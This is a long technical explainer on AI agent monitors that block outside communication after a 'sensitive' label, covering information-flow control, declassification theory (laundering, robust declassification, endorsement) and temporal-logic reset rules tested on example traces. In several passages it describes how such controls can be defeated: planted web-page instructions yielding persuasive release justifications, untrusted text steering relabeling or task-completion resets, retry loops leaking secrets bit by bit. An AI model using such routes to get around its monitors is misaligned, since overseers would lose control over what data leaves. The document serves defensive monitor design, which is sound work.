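# Clearing false "has seen sensitive data" flags in AI agent monitors

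## How one wrong label can block an agent for a whole session

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read mailboxes, open files, search the web and send messages. The same agent often handles private data and writes to people outside the organization, so many developers add an agent monitor, which is software outside the model that checks each proposed tool call against rules and allows or blocks it. One common rule blocks outside communication once the agent has read sensitive data. The monitor tracks this with a sticky flag, which stays set once anything sets it. The rule protects well against leaks, but the flag doesn't distinguish mislabeled data from a real secret, so one wrong "sensitive" label blocks the agent's outside communication for the rest of the session.

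### The agent, its trace and the labeler

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most agents run. A program passes the conversation so far to the model, which answers with text or requests a tool call with particular arguments. If the model requests a call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The model never runs a tool itself, so a monitor can check each requested call before the program runs it.

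The monitor works from the trace, the ordered record of the agent's tool calls, their results and related events such as approvals. It does not use the model's internal reasoning, which the method in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) neither observes nor constrains. The monitor's rules cannot use raw text, so something must first turn "the agent opened this file" into a symbol such as *sensitive* or *send*. The labeler, which can be a rule, classifier or model, decides whether a piece of data is marked sensitive. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a similar separation in TemporalGuard, a monitor for conversations: one step turns messages into true-or-false propositions, and another checks those against rules about the past.

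Kekatos and colleagues replayed a recorded run in which an agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool to confirm a deletion, and then carries out the deletion. Their software discards the first two calls and records the other two as the events *approval* and *destructive*. The run passes because the rule under test requires an approval before any destructive action. That result depends on both labels being correct. An early version of the software treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval and matched them in the names of unrelated tools for Slack, the chat service. The monitor receives only the labels, so it cannot detect such a mistake.

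### Why the flag stays set

In the notation of temporal logic, the basic rule is

□(send → ¬◆sensitive)

The box □ means "always", so whatever follows it must hold at every step of the trace. The diamond ◆ means "once in the past", so ◆sensitive is true at a step if the labeler recorded *sensitive* at that step or any earlier one. The arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". Under the rule, the agent may send something outside only if no sensitive data has turned up so far. The monitor enforces this by blocking any send that would break the rule.

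All the stickiness comes from the diamond. Suppose the labeler records *sensitive* at step 3. At step 4 there is an earlier step with the mark, and at step 400 there still is. In a working program this long memory shrinks to a single bit, which the monitor updates at each step *i*:

flag(i) = flag(i−1) ∨ sensitive(i)

where ∨ means "or". A chain of "or" never goes back from true to false.

It helps to compare this with the approval rule from Kekatos and colleagues, □∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a)), where ∀a means "for every *a*". There the past event permits something, and it goes on permitting it for the rest of the trace. A false event in the approval rule lets a bad action through; a false event in the sensitivity rule stops good ones. (Logics of this family also have a "since" operator and time windows, which can limit how far back a rule reaches.)

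An office agent might spend a morning on small errands, one of which involves the public holiday calendar. Anyone can look up the calendar, but this agent fetches it through a tool that requires a login, and the labeler marks the result sensitive.

| Step | Tool call | Labeler records | ◆sensitive | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up train times | nothing | false | allows |
| 2 | Email the times to a visiting client | send | false | allows |
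| 3 | Read the public holiday calendar | sensitive (wrongly) | true | allows |
| 4 | Email a caterer to move a lunch off the holiday | send | true | blocks |
| 5 | Read the office's opening hours | nothing | true | allows |
| 6 | Email the client the street address | send | true | blocks |

The email at step 4 uses information from the calendar, but harmlessly. The monitor blocks the email at step 6 even though it uses nothing from the calendar.

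The mistake is easy to make. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article on building such controls into working agents, suggests treating a tool's results as "private" by default if the tool requires authentication and supplies no labels of its own. This default is sensible because it errs on the safe side, but it wrongly labels a public calendar as private if the calendar is behind a login.

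*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor with explicit ways to recover from a block, proves that when a call fails because of who may receive the data, no sequence of further reads clears the failure. The office agent would still be blocked after opening twenty more public documents.

### Ordered labels and label creep

A yes-or-no flag is the simplest form of information-flow control, which labels every piece of data and orders the labels by how restrictive they are. An example policy in *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for agents that run shell commands, has four levels: Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. Other systems label data with a list of permitted readers, and a shorter list is more restrictive.

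When two pieces of data go into one result, the result takes their least upper bound, the lowest label at least as restrictive as both. With levels, that is simply the higher of the two. With reader lists it is the overlap. Microsoft gives the case of a user, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, which Alex and Priya may read. Marco, who has no right to the figures yet, has written to ask about them, and that message belongs to Alex and Marco. Any reply the agent writes after reading both could contain something from either, so its label is

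{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and the monitor will not let it go to Marco automatically. A looser label would permit a flow that one of the two sources forbids, which is the whole reason for taking the strict one.

Tether also gives the agent's working memory (its conversation) a label T, which starts at the bottom of the order. Each time the agent reads something with label ℓ, the monitor replaces T with T ⊔ ℓ, where ⊔ stands for the least upper bound. Since T ⊔ ℓ is at least as high as T, the label cannot fall. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that in their own system, with finitely many labels, the restrictions can tighten only finitely many times before they settle. The agent then continues with whatever permissions it has left.

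Labels that spread this way, from data to anything that may derive from it, are called taint, and they can spread beyond the conversation. Under the rules that Sistla and colleagues define, a file the agent writes to keeps its own label and also takes on the agent's current one. If the office agent writes lunch notes after step 3, the notes inherit the calendar's false label. A second session that opens the notes inherits it too, if file labels persist after the first session ends.

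It is hard to justify any method finer than tainting the entire conversation. In ordinary software, the source code shows which variables depend on which, but *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that any item in a language model's history could in theory influence the next tool call. That influence can't be inspected, so the safe assumption is that everything in the history affected the call. This leads to label creep, in which labels steadily rise until they restrict most data and most actions. Label creep is an old complaint about information-flow control, and agents make it worse. Users see harmless calls fail or get repeated confirmation requests.

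### Correction, declassification and removal

The office manager now has a blocked email and wants the flag cleared. At least three situations are possible, and each calls for different evidence.

The label may be wrong, as it is for the holiday calendar, and then it needs to be corrected. The relevant evidence is where the data came from, whether the same text is openly published, and who could already read it. The email's recipient and the agent's reason for sending it are irrelevant. A proper correction deletes the false event from the record and recomputes the flag from the remaining events. If the calendar was the only marked item, the flag is cleared. If the agent also opened the payroll file at step 5, the flag should stay. The lunch notes need the same recomputation.

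Existing designs give surprisingly little attention to correcting wrong labels. APPA uses a mechanism called a cast to work out the label of unlabeled data when a check first needs it. Kravchenko and colleagues deliberately prevent casts from loosening a bound the monitor has already established, because an unvetted classifier could otherwise relabel secrets as public. A cast would therefore help with a calendar that nobody had labeled, but not with one that already has a definite, wrong label.

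The label may also be correct, and someone with the authority to release the data may choose to do so. For example, instead of the public calendar, the agent may have read the company's own list of closing days, which is confidential until next month. The caterer needs to know about one Friday on the list, and the manager decides to tell them. This is declassification, the deliberate, authorized release of data from a confidentiality restriction. The evidence covers who approved the release, whether that person had the authority, exactly what is sent, and to whom. The list remains just as confidential after the email, so the flag should stay set. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer under an agent, works this way. A human approval covers a single send, tied to the exact content, the destination and a deadline, and the label on the source does not change. Lowering that label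 requires a separate authority.

An agent's own explanation of why a release is acceptable should carry little weight. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a control system for groups of agents, the mark for a sensitive read stays until an explicit release rule is met. A model's explanation may point to evidence but cannot clear the mark. That seems right, because an agent following instructions planted in a web page could produce an equally good explanation.

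The remaining possibility is that the label was right but the data is now out of the agent's reach. The agent read the payroll file on Monday, but by Wednesday the old messages have dropped out of the model's context (the text the model receives at each step), and perhaps a new session has started. The flag can be cleared only if someone can establish that both the file's text and everything derived from it have been removed.

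*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows that data can remain in a chat after the message that introduced it has left the model's context. In one test, a model received only the last five messages of a chat. The user's first message said that the user lived in Paris. The model generated the eighth message without the first in context, but its reply still contained information about the user's location because it drew on the fourth message, which had drawn on the first. Ohrimenko therefore proposes a strict definition of deletion, which requires removing the message, every message the model generated with it in context, every message generated with one of those in context, and so on.

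Long-term memory is where most of the leftovers sit. Several groups have planted secrets in an agent's memory and looked for what remained:

- Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, deleted the original record but left a summary in place. One direct question then recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases, against none for matched agents that had never received it.
- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, found the secret still recoverable from summaries in about 20% of cases after deleting only the raw text. Rewriting, dropping or redacting the summaries brought this to zero.
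- In the experiments of *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a small model wrote the agent's memories from conversations that contained 35 planted secrets. Fourteen of the secrets turned up word for word in what it wrote, and the topic came through for 22.

The two-thirds figure is less informative than it looks because the "summary" in that test was the old records joined together word for word, so the test measured how readily a small model repeats text it is given. The other two figures come from summaries that a model wrote. They are probably a better guide, but the samples are small (50 test cases for the 20%), the models are modest or dated, and a random code is an unusual secret. None of these rates would necessarily hold for a payroll file and a current model, but they do show that deleting the original does not prove the data is gone.

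Asking an agent for a secret is also a weak test of whether it has it. Saleh and colleagues found replies that contained the secret but were scored as failures to recover it, because the model had put the answer in a different field from the one the scoring program read. Models can also rebuild a secret without an exact copy. When the team stored a secret's components in separate records, along with the public rule for joining them, three models rebuilt it in 62% to 99% of cases.

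Starting a new session does not by itself show that an agent is free of sensitive data. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that when a design tracks labels only within one run, the labels disappear when the run ends but the agent's memory store remains. It proposes attaching the label to the memory entry so that both persist. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the clearest case of a justified reset. It presents a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked security proofs, in which a conversation's label is the upper bound of the labels on everything sent into it. A command called "clear" lowers that label by emptying the conversation, while values stored elsewhere keep their own labels. Few office agents keep their data so neatly separated, and thorough removal can destroy much of an agent's memory. *Forget the Lineage* reports that, for a typical memory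 writer that also reads earlier summaries, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 74.8% of the derived memories.

### What goes wrong with a single "clear" button

Suppose the monitor has one button that resets the bit to false, and the bit doesn't record which reading set it. The manager correctly judges that the calendar is public and presses the button. If the agent had also opened the payroll file that morning, the payroll data loses its protection too. This is a wrongful clearing, a reset made while the agent still holds data that should not go out.

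The same button causes different harm in other cases. If the manager presses it so that the agent can tell the caterer about one Friday, the agent may then send the full list of closing days to anybody. If the manager presses it because the payroll file has scrolled out of the conversation, it exposes any payroll data that a summary kept. The manager may have had a good reason in each case, but only for a narrower action than the one the button performs.

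People can easily mistake a block caused by a correct label for one caused by a false label. Suppose the agent opens the payroll file, which is correctly marked as sensitive, and then tries to email a street address to the client. The monitor blocks the email, and to the manager this looks just like the calendar problem. Here the file's label is correct, but it has spread to an email that contains nothing from the file. Marking payroll "public" would unblock the email but also allow payroll data to leak. The useful evidence is whether the email contains anything from payroll.

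*AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, treats this overspreading as a trade-off. One label for a whole session misses no real flow but is close to unusable, because a single untrusted web excerpt taints the session's entire memory. Labels on individual items are far more usable but sometimes miss a real flow. Some cases fall in between. In the Tether tests, a recursive file search opened every file, including secret ones, so it counted as a secret read whether or not the agent took in any of their content. Better tracking can prevent some of these blocks, for instance by keeping sensitive results outside the conversation, as the FIDES planner of Costa and colleagues does.

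There are three main remedies for a flag that is already set. Human review asks a person to judge the blocked call or the disputed label, and that person could in principle weigh any of the evidence above. Time or scope limits let the flag lapse after a fixed period or at the end of a task, on the assumption that the data is no longer in use by then. Re-labeling has another, usually stronger, labeler judge the flagged data again. This can settle whether the first label was right, but not whether a release is acceptable or whether the data is gone.

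## What declassification theory requires of a safe release

The sticky flag is an old design. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system for classified work that Clark Weissman described in 1969, kept a "high-water mark" for each job, which was the highest classification among the files the job had opened. Any file the job created got that classification, and the mark never fell. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula built a more general model, in which a program with access to secret files could not write to less secret ones. Working systems needed exceptions, so the model exempted "trusted subjects", programs that their operators relied on not to misuse the exemption.

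That exemption is all or nothing, much like the "clear" button, and provides no way to tell a proper release from an improper one. Later researchers looked for conditions a release must meet, and most of their work starts from a strict property called noninterference.

### Why noninterference rules out every useful release

Noninterference means that secrets have no effect on anything public. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, define it for a program *c* by comparing two runs:

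if M₁ =ℓ M₂, then ⟨M₁, c⟩ ≈ℓ ⟨M₂, c⟩

M₁ and M₂ are two possible starting memories, each giving a value to every variable. The sign =ℓ means they agree on every variable an observer at level ℓ may read, so they can differ only in what is secret from that observer. The sign ≈ℓ means if both runs finish, the observer still sees no difference at the end. The condition must hold for every pair of memories and every level.

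Now suppose a program reveals whether a secret number *h* is odd or even, by putting the answer in a public variable *l*:

l := declassify(parity(h))

The *declassify* operation lowers a value's label without changing the value. If the secret *h* is 2 in one run and 3 in the other, the starting memories look the same to the public but the final ones don't, so noninterference fails. It also fails for any other release that tells the recipient something about a secret, because the result must differ for at least two possible secrets. Only releases that reveal nothing about a secret, such as declassifying a constant, satisfy noninterference.

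Noninterference is too strict for most working systems. Even a password check violates it, because a failed login reveals that the password is not the one the user typed. The manager's email to the caterer about one Friday on the confidential list of closing days also violates it, because a different date would have produced a different email. A usable guarantee has to permit the email and still protect the rest of the list.

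### What, who, where and when

Researchers have proposed many weaker guarantees. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort them by the aspect of a release that each one controls:

- **What** goes out. A shop may log four digits of a card number, for example.
- **Who** controls the release. In the decentralized label model, this is the data's recorded owner.
- **Where** it happens. This can mean a place in the code, or a route between security levels, such as a rule that confidential data becomes public only by way of one designated component.
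- **When** it happens. A seller may hand over a software key only after the payment has gone through.

Controlling one aspect of a release doesn't control the others. In the card example, the policy allows the release of only four digits per purchase but doesn't restrict who picks them. Someone who can ask for different digits at each purchase eventually gets the whole number.

Sabelfeld and Sands define "what" a system releases by which secrets an observer cannot tell apart. An observer who knows only the parity of a secret whole number, for example, can rule out every candidate of the other parity but cannot distinguish between those that remain. A system therefore reveals at most the parity if any two secrets with the same parity produce the same public results. They leave out "why" because they consider the reason for a release part of the application's design, which comes before the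 code. That division seems sensible for agents too, because a monitor can compare a proposed email with an approved text but has no comparable test for whether the reason for sending it is good.

They also propose four principles as sanity checks on any definition of secure release. In the examples, *h* is secret and *l* is public.

| Principle | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | Rewriting code that contains no declassification, without changing what it does, never changes whether the program counts as secure | Replacing x + 1 with 1 + x should make no difference |
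| Conservativity | For a program with no declassification, "secure" means noninterference | "if h > h then l := 0" never changes *l*, so it should count as secure |
| Monotonicity of release | Adding a declassification to a secure program cannot make it insecure | Under a policy of "A or B, but not both", a program that releases A should stay secure if it also "releases" B in a way that reveals nothing about B |
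| Non-occlusion | A declassification cannot hide some other leak | In "if true then l := h×h else l := declassify(h×h)", the permission sits in a branch that never runs and should not excuse the branch that does |

A definition of security can satisfy three of these principles and still be nearly worthless. Sabelfeld and Sands construct one, "naive release", that meets every principle except non-occlusion. Under it, a program is secure if any two runs either look the same to the public or include a declassification in at least one of them. As with the "clear" button, a single declassification, however small, excuses every other leak in the run.

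### Restrictions with an owner

The decentralized label model, which Barbara Liskov developed with Andrew Myers, gives the most direct answer to the question of who may release data. *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control* (Myers, 1999) is motivated by downloaded programs such as applets, where the parties involved have no authority they all trust. A label is a set of policies, each with an owner and a list of readers. Data may go only to people whom every policy permits. A program acting with an owner's authority can add readers to that owner's policy or remove the policy, but it can't weaken anyone else's.

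Alex's reply to Marco, from the earlier example, shows what the owner's name adds. With owners, and with each owner counted as a reader, the label on the reply is

{Priya: Alex, Priya; Marco: Alex, Marco}

Alex is still the only reader in the overlap, but now anyone can see that Priya's policy keeps the reply from Marco. If Priya adds Marco as a reader, the reply can be sent to him. Alex cannot make that change without Priya's authority.

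A session-wide flag doesn't record who owns the sensitive data, so an office manager who clears it may also lift a restriction that only the payroll department has the right to lift. Recording the data's owner each time the agent reads something sensitive would fix this with little extra work. It wouldn't stop someone from misleading the owner or limit what goes out once the owner agrees.

### Laundering through an approved release

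Even a narrow permission can let out the wrong data. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that publishes an average salary while keeping the individual salaries secret. With two employees it is one line:

avg := declassify((h₁ + h₂)/2)

Now put another line in front of it:

h₂ := h₁
avg := declassify((h₁ + h₂)/2)

The declassified expression hasn't changed, but the "average" is now one person's salary. Sabelfeld and Myers call this laundering, which means using an approved release to reveal a different secret. A reviewer who checks only the release line would approve both programs.

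Under delimited release, a program may reveal nothing about secret data beyond the values of its declassified expressions. If two starting memories agree on all public data and on the value of every declassified expression, the program must produce the same public results from both. The expressions are evaluated in the starting memories, before the program changes anything.

Suppose the two employees' salaries are 2 and 3 in one memory and 3 and 2 in the other, so the average is 2.5 in both. The unaltered program publishes 2.5 each time and passes. The altered program fails because it publishes 2 in one case and 3 in the other.

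The same test catches some leaks that build up through repetition. In another of their examples, a shopping program may reveal whether a customer's secret balance covers a price. A version that repeats the check in a loop, updating the balance each time, reveals the whole balance bit by bit, and delimited release rejects it. Their automatic checker enforces the property by forbidding a program to change a variable before using it in a declassification. This rule is stricter than necessary because it also rejects a program that reduces a secret to its parity and then declassifies the result, even though that reveals less than the permission allows.

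For the office agent, an approval that refers to a field by name creates a similar danger. If the manager approves sending "the date field of the closing list" and the agent can edit its working copy before the email goes out, the field may contain something else by then. The approval has to refer to the value in the original file or, as in Agent libOS, to the exact final text.

Delimited release can't express "either of these secrets, but not both", because it assumes that every declassified expression may become known. It also ignores how hard a computation is. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that if a program may release a scrambled version (a hash) of a password, and no other password gives the same result, the definition also lets the program publish the password itself. Delimited release also fails the non-occlusion test in the table, because it collects permissions from everywhere in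 the code. In *Localized Delimited Release*, Askarov and Sabelfeld combine "what" with "where", and argue that preventing laundering requires defenses along several dimensions together.

### Keeping outsiders out of the decision

An attacker with no authority to release anything may still be able to steer someone who has it. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) addresses this by requiring that an active attacker, who can change part of the system, learn no more than a passive one, who only watches. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) develops this requirement for ordinary programs.

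Each piece of data has a confidentiality label, which determines who may read it, and an integrity label, which records how much the system trusts it. The attacker can read data below a fixed level of confidentiality and change data below a fixed level of integrity. Holes in the program mark the places where attacker-controlled code may run. A passive attacker leaves the original code in the holes, and an active attacker replaces it.

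The test then compares attacks. Let c[a] be the program with attack *a* in the holes. For any two attacks *a* and *a′* and any two starting memories, robustness requires:

if ⟨M₁, c[a]⟩ ≅ ⟨M₂, c[a]⟩, then ⟨M₁, c[a′]⟩ ≈ ⟨M₂, c[a′]⟩

Both symbols mean that the attacker sees no difference, and ≅ also requires both runs to finish. So if one attack leaves the attacker unable to tell two secrets apart, no other attack may reveal the difference. Requiring both runs to finish excludes attacks that reveal nothing only because they hang the program, since those attacks would be a misleading baseline.

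A short program shows the two ways to fail:

if x then y := declassify(z)

An outsider who can set *x* decides whether the release happens, and one who can copy a different secret into *z* decides what it contains. The program is robust only if an outsider can do neither. The checker that Myers and colleagues describe therefore permits a declassification only if the data is trusted and untrusted data did not influence whether the program reached that point. Once a program passes, a reviewer needs to judge only whether its releases are acceptable when the attacker does nothing, and doesn't have to consider each possible attack.

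Robustness does not limit how much a program releases. A program that posts the entire payroll file on a public website every morning is robust if no outsider can influence it. Robustness therefore complements delimited release but cannot replace it.

The condition is also very hard for an agent to meet. Once the office agent has opened an email from outside, that email may influence everything it does next, including its choice of what to send. Taken strictly, robust declassification then rules out every release the agent proposes. Myers and colleagues knew that their condition was too strict for many useful systems, so they added endorsement, a way to deliberately treat untrusted data as trusted. The resulting guarantee, qualified robustness, allows outsiders limited influence over what is released.

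In the office, a manager's approval can serve as an endorsement. If the manager reads the exact email and checks the recipient, the agent can influence only which emails it proposes. An approval based only on the agent's summary covers just the summary and leaves the email as untrusted as before.

### Endorsement has its own weakness

Careless endorsement can defeat a system that otherwise follows all these rules. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) gives the example of a password checker that endorses a user's guess and compares it with the stored password. In the flawed version, the guess can carry a "secret" label. Faulty code elsewhere can then pass in the stored password as the guess, which lets someone log in without knowing the password. The checker has treated the guess as the user's own, although the user could not have written it.

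Their other main example is a sealed-bid auction. Bob isn't allowed to read Alice's bid, but the rules let him submit a bid computed from it, such as Alice's bid plus one. The auctioneer endorses the result, and Bob wins at the lowest price that beats hers. Existing checkers accepted both example programs. The remedy, called transparent endorsement, is to endorse data only if the party who supplied it could have read it. Cecchetti and colleagues call the combination of this rule and robust declassification nonmalleable information flow.

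Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, restate all of these properties in the same form, with computer-checked proofs. A program has a property if every attacker achieves no more than some weaker attacker could. The properties differ only in how weak that second attacker is. They call what Bob does "mauling", which means changing data according to a formula that may use values the attacker cannot see.

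| Property | The weaker attacker |
|---|---|
| Noninterference | reads nothing and changes nothing |
| Robust declassification | reads public data but changes nothing |
| Transparent endorsement | reads nothing, and may replace untrusted data with values of its own but not maul it |
| Nonmalleable information flow | reads public data, and may replace untrusted data with values of its own but not maul it |

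Kanniwadi and Myers's definition depends only on what a program visibly does. If someone altered the auction program so that it always returned zero, it would still fail the 2017 definition, which counts endorsement events whether or not they affect the output. It would meet the new definition, since no bid can affect the outcome. They also prove that, for programs that pass their checker, it is enough to consider attackers who interact with the program at its declassifications and endorsements. This supports the common practice of concentrating review on those points. Such a checker cannot examine an agent's model, so a monitor could at best imitate the result by forcing every release and reset through a few well-guarded operations.

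The auction problem can also arise in the office. Suppose the agent reads the payroll file and then writes a note influenced by a supplier's message. If a reviewer endorses the note as simply "the supplier's text", the endorsement isn't transparent, because the supplier could not have read everything that went into the note, and payroll data may leave with it.

The LLMbda calculus, the small agent language from Garby and colleagues, includes an endorsement rule that resists one kind of manipulation. The rule computes the label of the endorsed value as

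pc ⊔ ⟨integrity of the target label, confidentiality of the value⟩

Here *pc*, the program-counter label, covers all the data that influenced the program's path to this point. If the path was trusted, endorsing an untrusted value makes it trusted. If the program reached this point by testing untrusted data, *pc* is untrusted, and combining it with the value's label makes the result untrusted again, so the endorsement runs but has no effect. The rule also preserves the value's confidentiality, so a secret password remains secret after endorsement.

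Garby and colleagues identify a gap in this protection. If an earlier endorsement has made an outsider's text trusted, code built from that text runs with a trusted *pc*, and its own endorsements take full effect. They suggest permanently marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse it again, but they have not yet formalized exactly what this guarantees.

The rule governs trust, so it supports only limited conclusions about clearing flags. Garby and colleagues note that exchanging the roles of integrity and confidentiality would turn it into a rule for declassification. Under that rule, a declassification would have no effect if it was reached through secret control, but it would still make the value public if it was reached through untrusted control. Making a monitor's resets robust therefore requires a separate check that nothing untrusted led to them.

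### What each remedy leaves open

Human review mainly covers the "who" of declassification, because a named person takes responsibility for the release. Under the decentralized label model, this person must also have authority over the restriction in question. The manager may have that authority for the closing list but not for payroll. Clicking "approve" covers "what" only if the screen shows the exact text and recipient, and "when" only if the approval expires. Robustness also requires that planted text not influence the manager's decision, whether through the agent's own explanation or a forged history entry.

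A time limit determines when a release happens, and sometimes timing is the right basis for one. The closing list becomes public next month, so a restriction that ends on the publication date reflects a real change in the data's status. A flag that lapses after 24 hours has no such basis, because payroll data is just as confidential a day later. Limits tied to the end of a task have a further problem if the agent itself declares the task finished, because an outside message can prompt that declaration and so influence whether the release happens. A clock beyond the agent's control removes that influence, although the agent can still wait for the deadline.

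Re-labeling addresses "what" but does not authorize a release. The second labeler also has to read the data it judges, and an outsider may have written part of that data, as with a shared document or an incoming email. The untrusted text then influences the decision to clear the flag, which robust declassification forbids no matter how capable the second model is. A labeler that relies instead on trusted facts about the source, such as its access list, avoids this problem but may be less accurate.

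The outcome of a reset request can leak information, because an outsider who sees whether an email arrives learns something about the data behind the decision. Garby and colleagues describe a similar fault in CaMeL, an agent system that separates planning from reading untrusted data. Its retry loop runs outside its flow tracking. One blocked run reveals at most one bit, which most such systems tolerate, but without a limit on retries the bits can add up to the whole secret. This is also a reason to cap repeated reset requests.

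None of the three covers all four aspects, so a sound reset probably has to combine several mechanisms. APPA makes a related division between three mechanisms: rulings on a release, sanitizers that clean data, and casts that assign labels.

### Whether correcting a false label is declassification

The holiday calendar was always public, so it seems odd to speak of "releasing" it, and the formal definitions support that intuition. Under the true labels, an email with the date of a public holiday makes nothing public depend on a secret, so noninterference holds. Sabelfeld and Sands call such a declassification harmless, and in the framework of Kanniwadi and Myers it gives the attacker nothing to exploit. Noninterference also takes the labels as given. On this view, correcting a label is different from declassifying data, which makes an exception without changing the labels.

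The monitor has only the recorded labels, so it can't distinguish a correction, which clears a false flag, from a release, which clears a true one. Suppose the agent reads the public calendar one morning and the labeler wrongly records *sensitive*. On another morning, it reads a confidential file and the labeler rightly records *sensitive*. If everything else available to the monitor is the same, any fixed rule gives the same answer both times. It either clears both flags and leaks the file, or clears neither and keeps blocking the calendar. If corrections had a lighter procedure, people would soon describe confidential files as mislabeled in order to use it.

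It therefore seems right to treat a correction as a declassification under the recorded label, with the same conditions on authority and outside influence. If anything, the standard should be higher, because an approved email releases one text to one recipient, while a corrected label lets the agent send the data to anyone from then on. If the correction is wrong, later checks against the labels won't catch it, since every guarantee in this theory is relative to the labels. A correction may also need approval from a different person. The calendar's label came from a default for tools behind a login, so authority to change it plausibly belongs to whoever maintains that default, and the office manager may not have it.

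Better evidence can distinguish the two mornings. The monitor could fetch the calendar again without logging in and compare the texts. A match shows that the text is already public, unless it is a confidential text that somebody leaked earlier. Sending it then tells the recipient nothing new about its contents, though the choice to send it might (a note about a public holiday in Lisbon hints at a trip there). For internal data, the source's access list can provide similar evidence. If the only new evidence is another model's opinion of the same text, both mornings remain possible, and the opinion changes only how likely each one is. Whether to clear the flag then depends on how often that model is wrong in each direction, and on how much worse a leak is than a blocked email.

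## Reset rules in temporal logic and their test on recorded traces

The monitor receives a correction as one more event in the trace, however good the evidence for it. Suppose the monitor records a *clear* event when the manager corrects the calendar's label. Under the basic rule, □(send → ¬◆sensitive), that event has no effect, because ◆sensitive is true if a *sensitive* event occurred anywhere in the past. Under other rules, the same event lifts one restriction or all of them.

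### "Since" and time windows

A *clear* should count only against readings that came before it, so a reset rule needs an operator that respects order. That operator is "since", written S. As Ulus (2026), in *Reelay*, defines it, φ S ψ is true when ψ held at some point in the past and φ has held continuously from then until now. So

¬clear S sensitive

means that the agent read something sensitive and no *clear* has come since. The monitor doesn't have to search the whole trace to evaluate this. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) gives the standard step-by-step update for "since", which for the flag becomes

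flag(i) = sensitive(i) ∨ (¬clear(i) ∧ flag(i−1))

Without the *clear* term, this rule is the sticky bit again. A *clear* has no effect on later readings, and if a *clear* and a reading fall on the same step, the flag stays set. The flag returns if the agent reopens the calendar and the labeler makes the same mistake, so clearing a flag is no substitute for fixing the labeler.

A window limits how far back an operator reaches. ◆[0,w] sensitive is true if the labeler recorded *sensitive* within the last *w* steps or seconds. To evaluate it, the monitor only has to store when the latest sensitive reading happened. *TEMPORA* (2025), a tool for checking timed properties, handles such limits with a clock that restarts at every matching event. With a two-hour window, the flag would therefore never clear for an agent that checks the mislabeled calendar every hour.

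### Four rules on one trace

These operators give at least four ways to write the rule. In the third, ∃d means "for some item *d*", and each event is labeled with the item it concerns.

| Rule | Formula | Blocks a send if |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent flag | □(send → ¬◆sensitive) | the agent has ever read anything marked sensitive |
| Global reset | □(send → ¬(¬clear S sensitive)) | no *clear* has come since the last sensitive reading |
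| Per-item reset | □(send → ¬∃d. (¬clear(d) S sensitive(d))) | some item is still uncleared since the agent last read it |
| Window | □(send → ¬◆[0,w] sensitive) | the last sensitive reading is at most *w* steps old |

Suppose the office agent reads the holiday calendar, which the labeler wrongly marks as sensitive, and then the payroll file, which it rightly marks. The manager clears the calendar. The agent then reads a public page and tries to send an email. The window reaches back two steps.

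| Step | Event | Permanent | Global reset | Per-item reset | Window, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sensitive(calendar), false | set | set | calendar | set |
| 2 | sensitive(payroll), true | set | set | calendar, payroll | set |
| 3 | clear(calendar) | set | off | payroll | set |
| 4 | public read | set | off | payroll | set |
| 5 | send | **blocks** | **allows** | **blocks** | **allows** |

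The permanent and per-item rules correctly block the email. The global reset allows it because, like the single "clear" button, it clears a bit that doesn't record which reading set it. The window also allows it, because the payroll reading ages out as two other events go by, not because of the manager's decision. One of those events is the correction of the calendar.

Without the payroll reading, the trace consists of the calendar, the *clear*, the public page and the send. The permanent rule still blocks the email, this time wrongly, and the other three rules allow it. The window rule would have allowed the email even if the manager had looked at the calendar and refused to clear it.

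A longer window doesn't help, because no value of *w* gets both traces right. In the first trace, the agent reads the payroll three steps before the send, so only a window of three or more blocks the leak. In the second, it reads the calendar three steps before the send, so any such window also blocks the harmless email. A window depends only on a label's age, and a false label can be as old as a true one.

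### What the per-item rule needs

The per-item rule gives the correct result on both traces, but it requires every reading and every *clear* to name its item, and the monitor must handle items that are not known in advance. The Reelay software that Ulus describes meets the second requirement by accepting rules about values that first appear while the monitor is running.

Derived data is harder to clear because the lunch notes have their own *sensitive* event, which clear(calendar) leaves in place. The monitor therefore has to record each item's sources before it can recompute a label. *AgentKernel* does this by identifying which parts of the source material support each entry in the agent's memory. A mistake here, which carefully written hostile text can cause, gives the entry too low a label. This risk is considered acceptable because a separate list of permitted operations still applies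 whatever the labels are.

Perfect bookkeeping would still leave the overspreading problem, because a correct payroll flag goes on blocking unrelated emails.

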